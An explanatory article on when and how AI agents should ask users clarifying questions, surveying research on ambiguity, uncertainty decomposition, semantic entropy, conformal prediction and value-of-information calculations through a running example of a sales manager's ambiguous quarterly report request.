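# When and how AI systems should ask users clarifying questions

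## What a clarifying question is, and what else a system can do when unsure

A clarifying question is one that a system asks its user to learn what the user wants or knows before it answers or acts. Search engines, voice assistants and AI agents must all choose between asking and going ahead. (An agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out a multi-step task with tools such as databases and email.) Research on that choice goes back to the decision theory and expert systems of the 1980s, and it has grown quickly since companies began giving agents long tasks with little supervision.

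Suppose that in mid-May a sales manager asks an agent for "the quarterly sales report". Her company's fiscal year starts on 1 February, so the agent cannot tell whether she means the last full calendar quarter (January to March) or the last full fiscal quarter (February to April). She might not notice a wrong guess, because the two reports share two of their three months.

### Ambiguity, underspecification and model uncertainty

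The manager's request is ambiguous because "quarterly" could mean either of two things. A request can also be underspecified, which means that it leaves out information the agent needs to carry it out as the user wants. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sort such gaps into four kinds, all of which could occur in the manager's request: the goal (does she want slides or a spreadsheet?), constraints (should returned orders count?), the input (which of two sales databases should the agent use?) and the context (who will read the result?). On their account, each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a complete answer, whereas an underspecified request can't be solved until the agent gets the missing information. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) instead counts an expression with several possible referents as one form of underspecification, which would probably include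 "quarterly". The label matters little here, because the manager can supply what is missing in either case.

With model uncertainty, the request is clear, but the system is unsure because of its own limits. If the manager had asked for net sales from 1 February to 30 April, for all regions, as a spreadsheet, the agent might still doubt whether its database query had subtracted the returned orders correctly. She could help only if she happened to know the right total. Checking the result against the accounts or using a better model would be more reliable than asking her.

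Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built a dataset that separates these sources of doubt. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, and human annotators checked each one. The first question in a set has a single correct answer, so any doubt comes from the model's knowledge. The second accepts any of several answers, such as a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third lacks so much context that nobody could answer it without asking for more. They recommend abstaining or consulting an outside source when the model lacks knowledge, and asking the user when the input is ambiguous. A question with several good answers needs neither. The model may look unsure because it spreads its probability over those answers, but any of them will do, just as the manager will hardly mind whether the bars in her chart are blue or green.

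Whether a system can recognize an ambiguity depends on what it knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 film. A model that has learned about only one of the films can give only one answer, so it has no reason to ask which film the user means. The paper therefore distinguishes world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a particular model can produce. Similarly, an agent with no knowledge of fiscal years would deliver January to March without recognizing that the quarter was ambiguous.

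Tang and colleagues also define a clarified version of a request as valid if it has exactly one answer and that answer is also correct for the original request. A question about who voiced Mowgli in 1967 has one answer, but that answer is wrong for the original. Two clarified versions that lead to the same answer count as equivalent. For example, if the manager's fiscal year began on 1 January, both readings of "quarterly" would produce the same report, so asking which one was meant would gain nothing. Their definition of ambiguity is too broad, because it treats every question with more than one correct answer as ambiguous, including the harmless cases that Goloburda and colleagues set aside.

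Statisticians have long distinguished epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data or a better model, from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data and cannot be reduced. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that this distinction breaks down for a system that talks to its user. The uncertainty in an underspecified question looks irreducible if the system must answer from a fixed input, but the system can reduce it by asking the user for the missing details.

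Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, turn this observation into a formula. Let z stand for what the user really means, and p_z for the true probabilities of the possible outcomes once z is known. Averaging p_z over everything the user might mean gives p, the best forecast that anyone could make from the request alone. The model's own forecast is q. If logarithmic loss measures the model's error, its expected loss splits into three parts:

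$$
\text{expected loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[H(p_z)]}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[KL(p_z \,\|\, p)]}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{KL(p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{epistemic}}
$$

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose 60% of managers who send this request mean the fiscal quarter and 40% mean the calendar quarter, but the agent estimates 90% and 10%. Once the agent knows which quarter the manager means, it knows which report is right, so the residual part is zero. The specification part is 0.97 bits and the epistemic part is 0.45 bits. Better training could correct the agent's estimates to 60% and 40% and remove the 0.45 bits, but the 0.97 bits would remain until the agent learned which quarter she meant.

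If the manager had asked for a forecast of next quarter's sales, the residual part would be above zero, because future sales are uncertain however clearly she words the request. Vashurin and colleagues point out that earlier methods attributed all the uncertainty left after clarification to the model's ignorance, even though some would remain for a model with perfect knowledge. A system can avoid that part of the risk only by declining to predict. Vashurin and colleagues' formula makes two simplifications that matter in practice. It assumes that the answer fully reveals the user's intent and that the set of possible outcomes is the same before and after clarification. It also measures uncertainty in bits and ignores how much a mistake would harm the user.

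Answers to clarifying questions can restore much of the performance lost when a request omits information. Pu and colleagues took tool-use tasks that the language model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete in full and deleted two pieces of information from each request. The model's success rate, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded, fell to 38.7%. It rose to 80.6% when the model could question a simulated user, a language model that had the deleted text. Real users may not know the answer or may misunderstand the question, so the recovery would probably be smaller with them.

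### Asking what the user wants and asking for permission

Agents also ask permission for actions they have already chosen, as in "Shall I send this to the whole sales team?" The user's answer changes what the agent is authorized to do, whereas an answer to a clarifying question changes the probabilities the agent assigns to possible readings of the request. An agent may need permission even when the request is unambiguous, for example before it deletes records or spends money.

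In practice, the two are easy to confuse. If the agent asks "I have the report ready, shall I send it?", a yes authorizes sending the report but is almost no evidence of which quarter the manager meant, because she may not have opened it. An agent that takes the yes as confirmation of the fiscal reading is relying on an answer to a different question. Asking "Shall I send the February–April report to the sales team?" raises both points, though a hurried reader can still approve it without noticing the months.

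### What a system can do instead of asking

Pu and colleagues note that asking a question interrupts the person and delays the work, and that asking too often reduces trust. The agent has several other options, each sufficient under different conditions.

An agent that is unsure whether a manager wants fiscal or calendar quarters in a report can look the answer up. The last three reports she received may all cover fiscal quarters, or the company's finance handbook may say which kind the sales department uses. A search is enough when a record exists, the agent is allowed to read it, and reading it takes less effort than the manager would spend on a reply. But records describe past practice, and she may want calendar quarters this time to compare her figures with a competitor's.

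The system can act on a stated assumption. For example, it can produce the fiscal report and write "February to April" at the top. This works well if one reading is much more likely than the others, a mistake is easy to undo, and the user will see the statement before anyone relies on the result. It works badly if the report goes straight to the board. In one study, agents that had to guess missing information usually failed. Pu and colleagues removed information from office tasks set in a simulated software company, which gave them 233 requests, and ran agents on each several times. The agents inferred what was missing and succeeded every time on 15 requests, failed every time on 146, and had mixed results on 54. In the other 18, the deletion had turned the request into a different but complete task. The researchers favoured removing information that was important and hard to guess, so these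 proportions are a poor guide to everyday requests.

Agents often made confident, wrong assumptions when a request contained a vague phrase such as "the file", but sometimes noticed the gap when information was simply left out. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a recurring caveat in research on the subject is that agents tend to be overconfident. Overconfidence limits the value of stated assumptions, because an agent can state only the ones it knows it is making. Some gaps cannot be detected from the request itself. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request for all users between 18 and 34, which still makes sense as a request for all users if the ages are left out.

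The agent can also offer several versions, in this case both reports, clearly labelled. Two reports are quick to produce and compare. But if the agent is also unsure about returned orders and about which of three regions to cover, there are twelve combinations, and the manager has to sort through them when a single question might have spared her the work.

The agent can also start with the work that both readings require. February and March belong to both quarters, so it can collect and check those figures first and leave January and April for later. This makes sense whenever the readings share much of the work and the agent can undo what it does. The agent still has to settle which reading is right, but that may be easier by then.

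Finally, the agent can wait. If the manager is still typing, or if the finance department will circulate its template on Thursday for a report due on Friday, the agent will get the information without asking. Waiting is a poor choice when no more information is coming and the deadline is near. Decision theory provides rules for choosing among all these options by comparing the expected harm of a mistake with the burden of asking.

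### Mediation in systems that sense their surroundings

Designers of sensor-based systems faced the same choice well before language-model agents existed. A context-aware system uses sensors to infer its user's situation, such as where she is or who is with her, and adapts to it. Many such systems treated the inference as fact. Dey, Mankoff and colleagues (2002), in *Distributed mediation of ambiguous context in aware environments*, assumed the inference would often be uncertain and let the user resolve the uncertainty through a dialogue with the system. They called this dialogue mediation.

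They did not expect automatic methods to make the dialogue unnecessary. Combining several sensors lowers the error rate, but sensors and the software that interprets them still make mistakes. Two different situations can also produce nearly the same readings, and no sensor can detect some relevant facts, such as whether a person walking out the door plans to be back in five minutes.

Their architecture, a software layer between the sensors and the applications, therefore keeps the competing interpretations instead of passing on only the most likely one. An application can use the uncertain information, wait until someone has resolved it, or start a mediation. When the user resolves the uncertainty, the architecture sends the result to the other applications that depend on it. The mediation is "distributed" because people move around, and the device that asks a person a question need not be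 the one that sensed them.

One of their applications is an In/Out Board, a display that shows who is at home. Sensors near the door detect that somebody has passed, and the system infers who it was and which way they were going. It then announces its guess aloud, and the person can correct it or walk on. Mediation in this sense covers more than clarifying questions. The board makes a statement and leaves room for a correction, much as the sales agent does when it writes "February to April" at the top of the page. This suits a household display, where a wrong entry does little harm and the person concerned is close enough to hear the guess. It is harder for a manager to object when she opens her report two days later.

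### Grounding and shared concepts

People settle uncertain meanings all the time, mostly without noticing. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term grounding for the work participants in a conversation do to establish that they have understood one another. In one recorded exchange they analyse, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats the last words as a question, he confirms them, and then she answers no. In their view, he had not succeeded in asking his question until she showed that she understood it. A contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. "Calendar or fiscal?" belongs to the acceptance phase of the manager's request, because the agent has registered her words correctly but does not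 yet know what she meant.

Speakers aim for understanding "sufficient for current purposes", a standard Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. The same request can therefore need a clarifying question on one occasion and not on another. If the manager only wants to know whether sales are rising, either quarter may do, but a filing to investors requires the exact months.

Clark and Brennan add that people look for positive evidence of understanding, not just the absence of a complaint. This evidence can be a nod, an "uh huh", continued attention, or a fitting next turn, if that turn shows that the understanding is correct. If the agent titles its report "Sales, February to April", the manager can see how it understood her. The title "Q1 sales" also looks like a fitting reply, but it leaves her meaning as uncertain as before.

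Clark and Brennan also explain why so many requests arrive incomplete. Speakers try to minimize the combined effort of both parties, and a rough utterance followed by a quick repair often takes less effort than a perfect one. Sometimes the speaker cannot know in advance what the listener needs. The manager, for example, may not know that her agent has two calendars to choose from. Clark and Brennan studied conversations between people, in which a repair takes a second or two. The trade-off is different when the agent's question reaches the manager an hour after she has turned to other work.

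A repair also depends on words that both sides understand. Computer scientists discuss this requirement using the term ontology, which Thomas Gruber defined as an explicit specification of a conceptualization. *What is an Ontology?* explains that a conceptualization consists of the objects and concepts that someone assumes to exist in an area of interest, and the relations among them. A shared ontology is a set of concepts and relations that the system reasons with and the user understands.

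The sales report needs only a small shared ontology. Its concepts are sale, month, calendar quarter and fiscal quarter. Its relations are that every sale falls in a month, that each kind of quarter consists of three consecutive months, and that the first calendar quarter starts in January and the first fiscal quarter in February. The company's database may contain other concepts, such as a "posting period" that assigns each sale to the date an accountant entered it. The agent can reason with posting periods, but if the manager has never heard of them, they are not part of the shared ontology and she could only guess at the answer to a question about them. She can answer "January to March, or February to April?" because months mean the same thing to her and to the agent.

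## Finding out that a request is unclear

The sales manager's agent has to notice that her request has two readings before it can ask "January to March, or February to April?" She gives no sign of this because the request seems complete to her. The agent can look for signs of ambiguity in its language model's stated confidence, in how much the model's answers vary when it repeats the task, or in a list of the request's possible meanings. All of these signals also reflect uncertainty that has nothing to do with the user's wording, and much of the research is about telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

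### Stated confidence

The easiest signal to obtain is a confidence score that the model writes next to its answer, such as "confidence: 0.6", because it requires no access to the model's internals and no repeated runs. But a score of 0.6 could reflect uncertainty about the database query, in which case the agent should check its work, or about which quarter the manager wants, in which case it should ask her.

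*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* tests a simple remedy in which the model reports two numbers at every step. Action confidence is how likely the model estimates its next action is to help complete the task as it understands it. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 if it leaves open a detail the user probably has a preference about, and 1 if critical details are missing. The model states its request uncertainty before it chooses an action, and it must ask a clarifying question if that number is 0.5 or higher.

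The test used simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail such as the colour of a shirt or the object to put in a container. It scored the agents by F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of unclear requests that led to a question. Averaged over five language models, the two-number method's F1 on the household tasks was 73% higher than that of agents that reported a single confidence number. But it averaged only 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks, while an agent that asked about every request would score 0.67, because half the requests were unclear. On average, the method decided correctly whether to ask or go ahead on 68% of the household tasks and 49% of the shopping tasks, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

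No single threshold suited all five models. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's household F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07. A stated uncertainty of 0.6 evidently means different things in different models, so developers have to choose a threshold for each model.

### Disagreement among sampled answers

Developers can also run the model several times on the same request, with some randomness in how it generates text, and see whether the answers agree. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, using a game in which a speaker describes one of three pictures and a listener has to pick it out. The pictures were grids of nine coloured squares, and the descriptions came from people who had played the game in an earlier study. Three models played the listener. The researchers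 ran each model five times per round and used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence. In a second experiment, they told the models to ask a clarifying question whenever they were uncertain.

| Model | Correct without asking | Agreement among five runs | Rounds in which it asked | Correct without asking, in those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 99% | 13% | 71% |
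| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 91% | 24% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 88% | 0% | – |

The smallest model's repeated runs agreed with each other 88% of the time, but its answers were correct about half the time. Repeated runs of one model share that model's mistakes, so their agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

GPT-5-mini mostly asked when it needed to, in rounds that it had found hard in the first experiment. It asked in 6% of the rounds with clearly different grids and 17% of those with similar ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked almost twice as often, but no more often in the hard rounds than in the easy ones. Only 42% of its 116 questions were relevant to the task. Some of the others just asked which grid the speaker meant. When one of the researchers played the speaker and answered all 116 questions, the model's accuracy in those rounds fell from 78% to 74%, a difference of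 four rounds that may be due to chance.

Counting agreement is easy when there are only three possible answers. Written answers are harder to compare, because "Sales fell 3%" and "Revenue was down by three per cent" share hardly a word and mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) therefore group answers by meaning before they measure disagreement. The result is semantic entropy:

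$$
E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i
$$

Here p_i is the share of answers in group i. Suppose the manager's agent drafts her report ten times. If all ten drafts cover the same quarter, E is zero. With natural logarithms, E is 0.33 nats for a nine-to-one split between the quarters, 0.50 for an eight-to-two split and 0.69 for an even split.

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) collects answers from several language models and treats an entropy of 0.45 or more as a sign that the request needs clarification. If the entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, an eight-to-two split among the answers is enough. Using several models has an advantage over running one repeatedly, because the others may not share its habit of assuming calendar quarters. But the models also differ in what they know, so they can disagree even when the request is clear.

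### Separating ambiguity from model uncertainty

Suppose the manager has fully specified her request by asking for net sales across all regions from 1 February to 30 April. The agent runs ten times and reports one total in five runs and a different total in the other five, because half of its database queries subtract returned orders twice. The semantic entropy is 0.69, the same as for the even split between quarters, but the manager has nothing to clarify.

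The opposite error is harder to catch. If the model always takes "quarterly" to mean calendar quarters, ten runs produce ten reports on January to March, and the entropy is zero although the request is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues describe some requests that draw varied answers although a reasonable assumption would settle them, and others that draw uniform answers although they lack essential information. They therefore use another model to judge whether the request is complete, and a further model to resolve conflicts between that judgment and the entropy.

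A more direct way to separate the two kinds of doubt is to vary the request before varying the answers. The model writes several clarified versions of the request, one for each reading, and answers each version several times. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* refers to this technique as input clarification ensembling. If r stands for a reading and p(r) for its probability, the entropy of all the answers together splits into two parts:

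$$
H(\text{answer}) = \underbrace{H(\text{answer}) - \sum_r p(r)\,H(\text{answer} \mid r)}_{\text{between readings: ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\sum_r p(r)\,H(\text{answer} \mid r)}_{\text{within readings: everything else}}
$$

For "the quarterly sales report", the model writes a calendar version and a fiscal version, gives them equal probability, and answers each one consistently. The entropy within each version is zero, so all 0.69 nats come from the difference between versions, and the agent should ask the user which one they mean. The fully specified request has only one version, so all 0.69 nats come from inconsistent answers to it, and the agent should check its query.

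The part of the uncertainty that comes from differences between readings estimates the specification term in Vashurin and colleagues' formula, using the model's own probabilities in place of the true ones. It therefore misses readings that the model can't produce. For example, a model with no information about fiscal years will not write a fiscal-year version of the request. The method also requires many model runs. Three readings with five answers each take 15 runs, and an agent that repeated the test at each of 30 steps would need 450.

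### Listing the readings

Having the model list the possible readings and give each one a probability, without answering any of them, takes less computation. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared such lists with the probabilities that a model computes internally as it generates text. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells an AI system which pieces to place. The system sees 24 pieces but not the target. Many of the pieces are similar, so an instruction such as "place the pink spiral piece" may fit two of them.

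The model GPT-4.1 placed a piece in 554 turns and chose the right one in 53% of them. The researchers measured how far each kind of confidence differed from this accuracy, and how often a correct placement had higher confidence than a wrong one. The second measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

| Source of confidence | Average confidence | Gap between confidence and accuracy | AUROC |
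|---|---|---|---|
| Internal probability of the chosen piece | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| The same, rescaled using known answers | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Probability in the model's own list | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The list gave a far more realistic estimate of how often the model was right, without using any known answers for correction. It was hardly better at identifying wrong placements, since the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

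The researchers then replayed single turns to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and varied the difficulty in two ways. When they made the instructions vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77% and the entropy of the listed probabilities rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats, as it should. When they kept the instructions the same but put similar pieces on the board, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the entropy hardly changed. The model often shifted nearly all of its probability from the right piece to a similar wrong one, rather than dividing it among the similar pieces. This matters for the manager's agent because many requests are clearly worded and ambiguous only because of the situation. For example, "Take the figures from the sales database" sounds precise but is ambiguous if the company has two sales databases.

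All three models asked more often as the entropy of their lists rose, but none asked often. With the board shown as an image, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were partly well targeted, since it asked on 22% of the turns where the system in the original recording had chosen wrongly and on 11% of those where it had chosen correctly. That difference disappeared when the researchers described the board in words.

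Asking questions more often based on entropy would not have helped much, because entropy only weakly predicted the models' own errors (AUROC 0.55 to 0.66). Poelitz and colleagues calculate that flagging every placement with above-median entropy would catch 57% to 68% of the wrong placements but also flag 41% to 48% of the correct ones.

### Conformal prediction as a trigger

Once an agent has given each reading of a request a probability, it still needs a threshold below which it can ignore a reading. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this threshold from past cases and guarantees how often the right reading will pass it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applies this method to clarifying questions. A language model proposes several next actions for a robot and gives each one a probability. The robot asks a person for help unless exactly one action passes the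 threshold.

The same procedure would work for the sales agent. Suppose the company has 99 past requests for which somebody later established what the user had meant. The agent lists the readings of each request with their probabilities, and the score of a reading is one minus its probability. The company records the score of the reading that turned out to be right, which is high when the agent had thought that reading unlikely. With n past cases and an accepted error rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where

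$$
k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil
$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.78, the agent keeps every reading with a score of 0.78 or less, or in other words a probability of at least 0.22.

Suppose the agent gives the fiscal quarter a probability of 0.70, the calendar quarter 0.25, and the three months up to today 0.05. The first two readings pass the threshold, so the agent asks which one the user means. For a colleague in the finance department, who nearly always works with fiscal quarters, the probabilities might be 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. Only the fiscal quarter passes, so the agent goes ahead without asking. The agent should also ask when no reading passes, for example when five readings have a probability of 0.20 each.

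The guarantee assumes that the new request comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. The score of its correct reading is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 90% chance that the score is among the lowest 90 and the correct reading passes the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

The guarantee depends on the new request resembling the old ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that the order in which the 100 cases arrived must carry no information. If the company calibrates on requests from the sales department and then gives the agent to the lawyers, or changes its fiscal year, the 90% guarantee no longer holds. The agent's list must also contain the correct reading, because a reading the agent did not generate cannot pass any threshold.

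Even when these conditions hold, 90% is an average over all requests, so the correct reading might pass in 99% of routine requests but only 50% of those that mention a quarter. The figure also doesn't apply separately to the requests on which the agent goes ahead without asking. If the agent goes ahead on 40% of requests, and the 10% that fail are all among them, it acts on a wrong reading in 25% of the cases where it doesn't ask.

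Conformal prediction controls how often the agent drops the correct reading, but it can do so with few questions only if the underlying probabilities separate right readings from wrong ones. In the puzzle game, GPT-4.1's internal probabilities averaged 97% for the piece it placed, although it was wrong almost half the time, so the correct piece must often have received only a few per cent. A threshold low enough to include the correct piece 90% of the time would have to include very improbable pieces, and the system would probably ask questions on many turns where it was right.

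### Checking whether the user is needed

A sentence in a request can be unclear on its own but clear when read with the rest of the request. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in operations research, which uses mathematical models to plan things like production and deliveries. A production planner may tell an AI system a plant's regular capacity but forget to mention scheduled overtime. The system would then build a model that matches the request but leaves out the overtime, and might recommend outsourcing orders that the plant could have filled itself.

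Their check considers every version of the problem that is compatible with the description. An error or omission is recoverable if at least one such version exists and all of them imply the same correction. For example, if the planner writes that the budget is "approximately 80", the system can correct the figure when a later sentence gives the exact total, but it has to ask when no other sentence settles it. A description is sufficient only if every error or omission in it is recoverable.

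One language model writes a corrected description. A second model, the verifier, then checks whether the original description was sufficient. It does not rely on the first model's version, because a plausible correction can hide that information was missing. The verifier either accepts the description or flags it for clarification and lists what is missing.

She and her colleagues tested the verifier on 414 descriptions into which they had introduced errors. Of these, 323 were insufficient, and the verifier caught 286 of them. It also asked for clarification on 34 of the 91 sufficient ones. In total, it sent the user 94 fewer descriptions (22.7%) than a policy of always asking would have. However, 37 of those 94, or about two in five, were insufficient and should have gone to the user.

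The saving would be different on ordinary requests. Always asking works well when 78% of descriptions are insufficient. If only one request in ten were insufficient and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, it would send about 42% of requests to the user, and four in five of those would already be sufficient.

A model can repair an error correctly even when the description does not contain the answer. The best model in the study, which She and colleagues trained for the task, repaired 94% of the recoverable errors and 80% of the unrecoverable ones. The same procedure produced the errors in its training data and in the test, so the model may have learned which mistakes were typical and guessed well. Such guesses would probably succeed less often with real users.

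An agent that can read files could apply the same check to everything it can access. By the strict definition, it would still have to ask the manager after reading her earlier reports, because the calendar reading would remain possible. The check does not depend on how likely a guess is to be right or how much harm a wrong one would do.

### Giving detection to a separate agent

Watching for gaps in a request takes effort that a model could spend on the task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the prompts asked for more reports about uncertainty. In tasks on simulated websites, it fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. When agents with the longer prompt failed at tasks that the simpler agents completed, they had often spent much of their reasoning on whether the goal was clear and little on what to do next.

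Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, avoid this by dividing the work between two agents. One explores and edits the code, while the other follows the record of the first agent's work and looks for missing information. They tested the pair on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems from real projects, in a version that lacked crucial details. With the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents resolved 69.4% of the problems, against 61.2% for a single agent. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a practitioner's article that summarizes the study, an agent that could not ask resolved 54.8%, and one that received the full problem description resolved 70.4%. The pair therefore did nearly as well as an agent that had all the details. Part of its lead over the single agent may come from the extra computation a second agent uses.

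The same article reports that the pair asked questions on 69% of the problems, about three on each. On the other 31% it resolved 76.9%, almost the same as the 77.6% for the agent that could not ask, which suggests that those problems needed no question. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair also resolved 69.4% but asked questions on 87% of the problems, almost nine on each. A system with no limit on questions can therefore have a good success rate even if it is poor at detecting which requests are unclear.

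Edwards and Schuster's method looks weaker when the number of questions is limited. *CONTRA* (2026) allowed each system five questions on a different set of coding tasks and found that their method often missed necessary ones. *CONTRA*'s own method, which searches widely for possible questions and then discards those that are not needed, had the highest F1 with all four models tested. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but it points to a real weakness. Any detector that leaves the decision to a model's own judgement has no list of possible gaps to check against.

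## Deciding whether to ask or act

Suppose the manager's agent gives the fiscal quarter a probability of 0.7 and the calendar quarter 0.3. Whether it should ask her or go ahead depends on both these probabilities and how much harm a wrong report would do. If the report goes to investors, even a 5% chance of the wrong quarter may justify a question. Decision theory gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good that outcome is for the user, and recommends the option with the highest utility on average.

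### Doing nothing, asking or acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this idea to LookOut, a Microsoft research program that added automatic scheduling to the Outlook email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to look at her calendar or make an appointment, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut stayed in the background, asked her whether she wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct.

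Let p be the probability that she wants the service. Horvitz compares the expected utilities of the three options:

$$
\begin{aligned}
EU(\text{act}) &= p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)\\
EU(\text{do nothing}) &= p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)\\
EU(\text{ask}) &= p\,u(D,G) + (1-p)\,u(D,\neg G)
\end{aligned}
$$

A stands for acting, ¬A for doing nothing and D for a dialogue with the user. G means that she wants the service, and ¬G that she doesn't. Horvitz gives no numbers for the utilities, but invented ones show how the rule works:

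| | She wants an appointment | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 |

Doing nothing has a utility of 0.4 even when she wants an appointment, because she can still make it herself. With these numbers, acting has an expected utility of p, doing nothing 1 − 0.6p, and asking 0.7 + 0.15p. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6p = 0.7 + 0.15p, which gives p = 0.40. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.15p = p, which gives p ≈ 0.82. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 0.40, ask between 0.40 and 0.82, and act above 0.82. If it could not ask, it would have to switch from doing nothing to acting at p = 0.625, where both options have an expected utility of 0.625, compared with 0.79 for asking.

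The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is in a hurry, doing nothing might score only 0.1 when she wants an appointment, and LookOut should start asking at a probability of 0.29. If she is absorbed in other work, a needless question might score 0.5 instead of 0.7, which narrows the range in which LookOut should ask to between 0.53 and 0.77. If a needless question scored less than 0.25, LookOut should never ask.

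Horvitz let users set the utilities or, more simply, the two thresholds. He also designed LookOut to make needless questions less annoying. If the user did not respond, the cartoon character asking the question made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. When LookOut could not determine the exact time of a meeting, it could open the calendar at the right week and leave the rest to the user.

This scheme requires someone to assign a value to asking. The 0.85 and 0.7 in the table make sense if the user answers truthfully, because LookOut can then take the right action. That action is worth 1 in either case, minus 0.15 for the effort of answering a useful question or 0.3 for the annoyance of a pointless one. The value of asking is harder to estimate when the question has many possible answers or the user's answer may be wrong.

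### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent expects its decision to be with an answer than without one. Statisticians worked out the idea in the 1960s to decide whether an experiment was worth running. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that use language models.

Let θ be a reading of the request, b(θ) the probability the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) the utility of action a if θ is what the user meant. If the agent acts now, it should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is

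$$
V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)
$$

If it asks question q and the user answers y, it updates its probabilities to b_y and chooses the best action for those. It can't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible answers according to how likely each one is:

$$
V_{\text{post}}(b,q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q,b)\,V(b_y)
$$

The value of the question is the difference between the two:

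$$
VoI(q) = V_{\text{post}}(b,q) - V(b)
$$

The agent asks only if this value exceeds c, the cost of asking.

For the quarterly report, suppose a right report is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. If the agent goes ahead without asking, it should write the fiscal report, which has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it asks and the manager always answers correctly, it will always deliver the right report, worth 10. Asking is therefore worth 10 − 7 = 3.

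Now suppose she sometimes answers carelessly, so her answer is right 90% of the time, whichever quarter she means. She then says "fiscal" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the agent's probability for the fiscal quarter rises to 0.63/0.66 ≈ 0.95. She says "calendar" with probability 0.34, and the agent's probability for the calendar quarter rises to 0.27/0.34 ≈ 0.79. Either way, the agent should do as she says. It will deliver the right report 90% of the time, for an expected utility of 9, so the question is worth 2.

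If asking carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask in both cases. If a correct report were worth only 1, the question would be worth 0.3 with a perfect answer and 0.2 with the less reliable one. Both values are below the penalty, so the agent should write the fiscal report without asking.

An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the agent already thinks there is a 90% chance that the manager means the fiscal quarter, and her answers are still right 90% of the time. If she says "calendar", the two readings become equally likely, so the agent has no reason to switch from the fiscal report, and asking has no benefit.

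The value of asking also depends on the agent's other options. Suppose the agent can send both reports, clearly labelled, and the manager needs only a moment to discard one. That might be worth 9.5 whichever quarter she means. Even a perfect answer would then add only 0.5, so the agent should send both.

### Testing the calculation with language models

Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate most of the numbers. The model assigns a probability to each reading of the request, proposes questions with a fixed set of answers, and predicts how a user with each reading in mind would respond. It then re-estimates the probabilities of the readings for each hypothetical answer. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, incorporates the user's answer, and repeats this until no question is worth asking.

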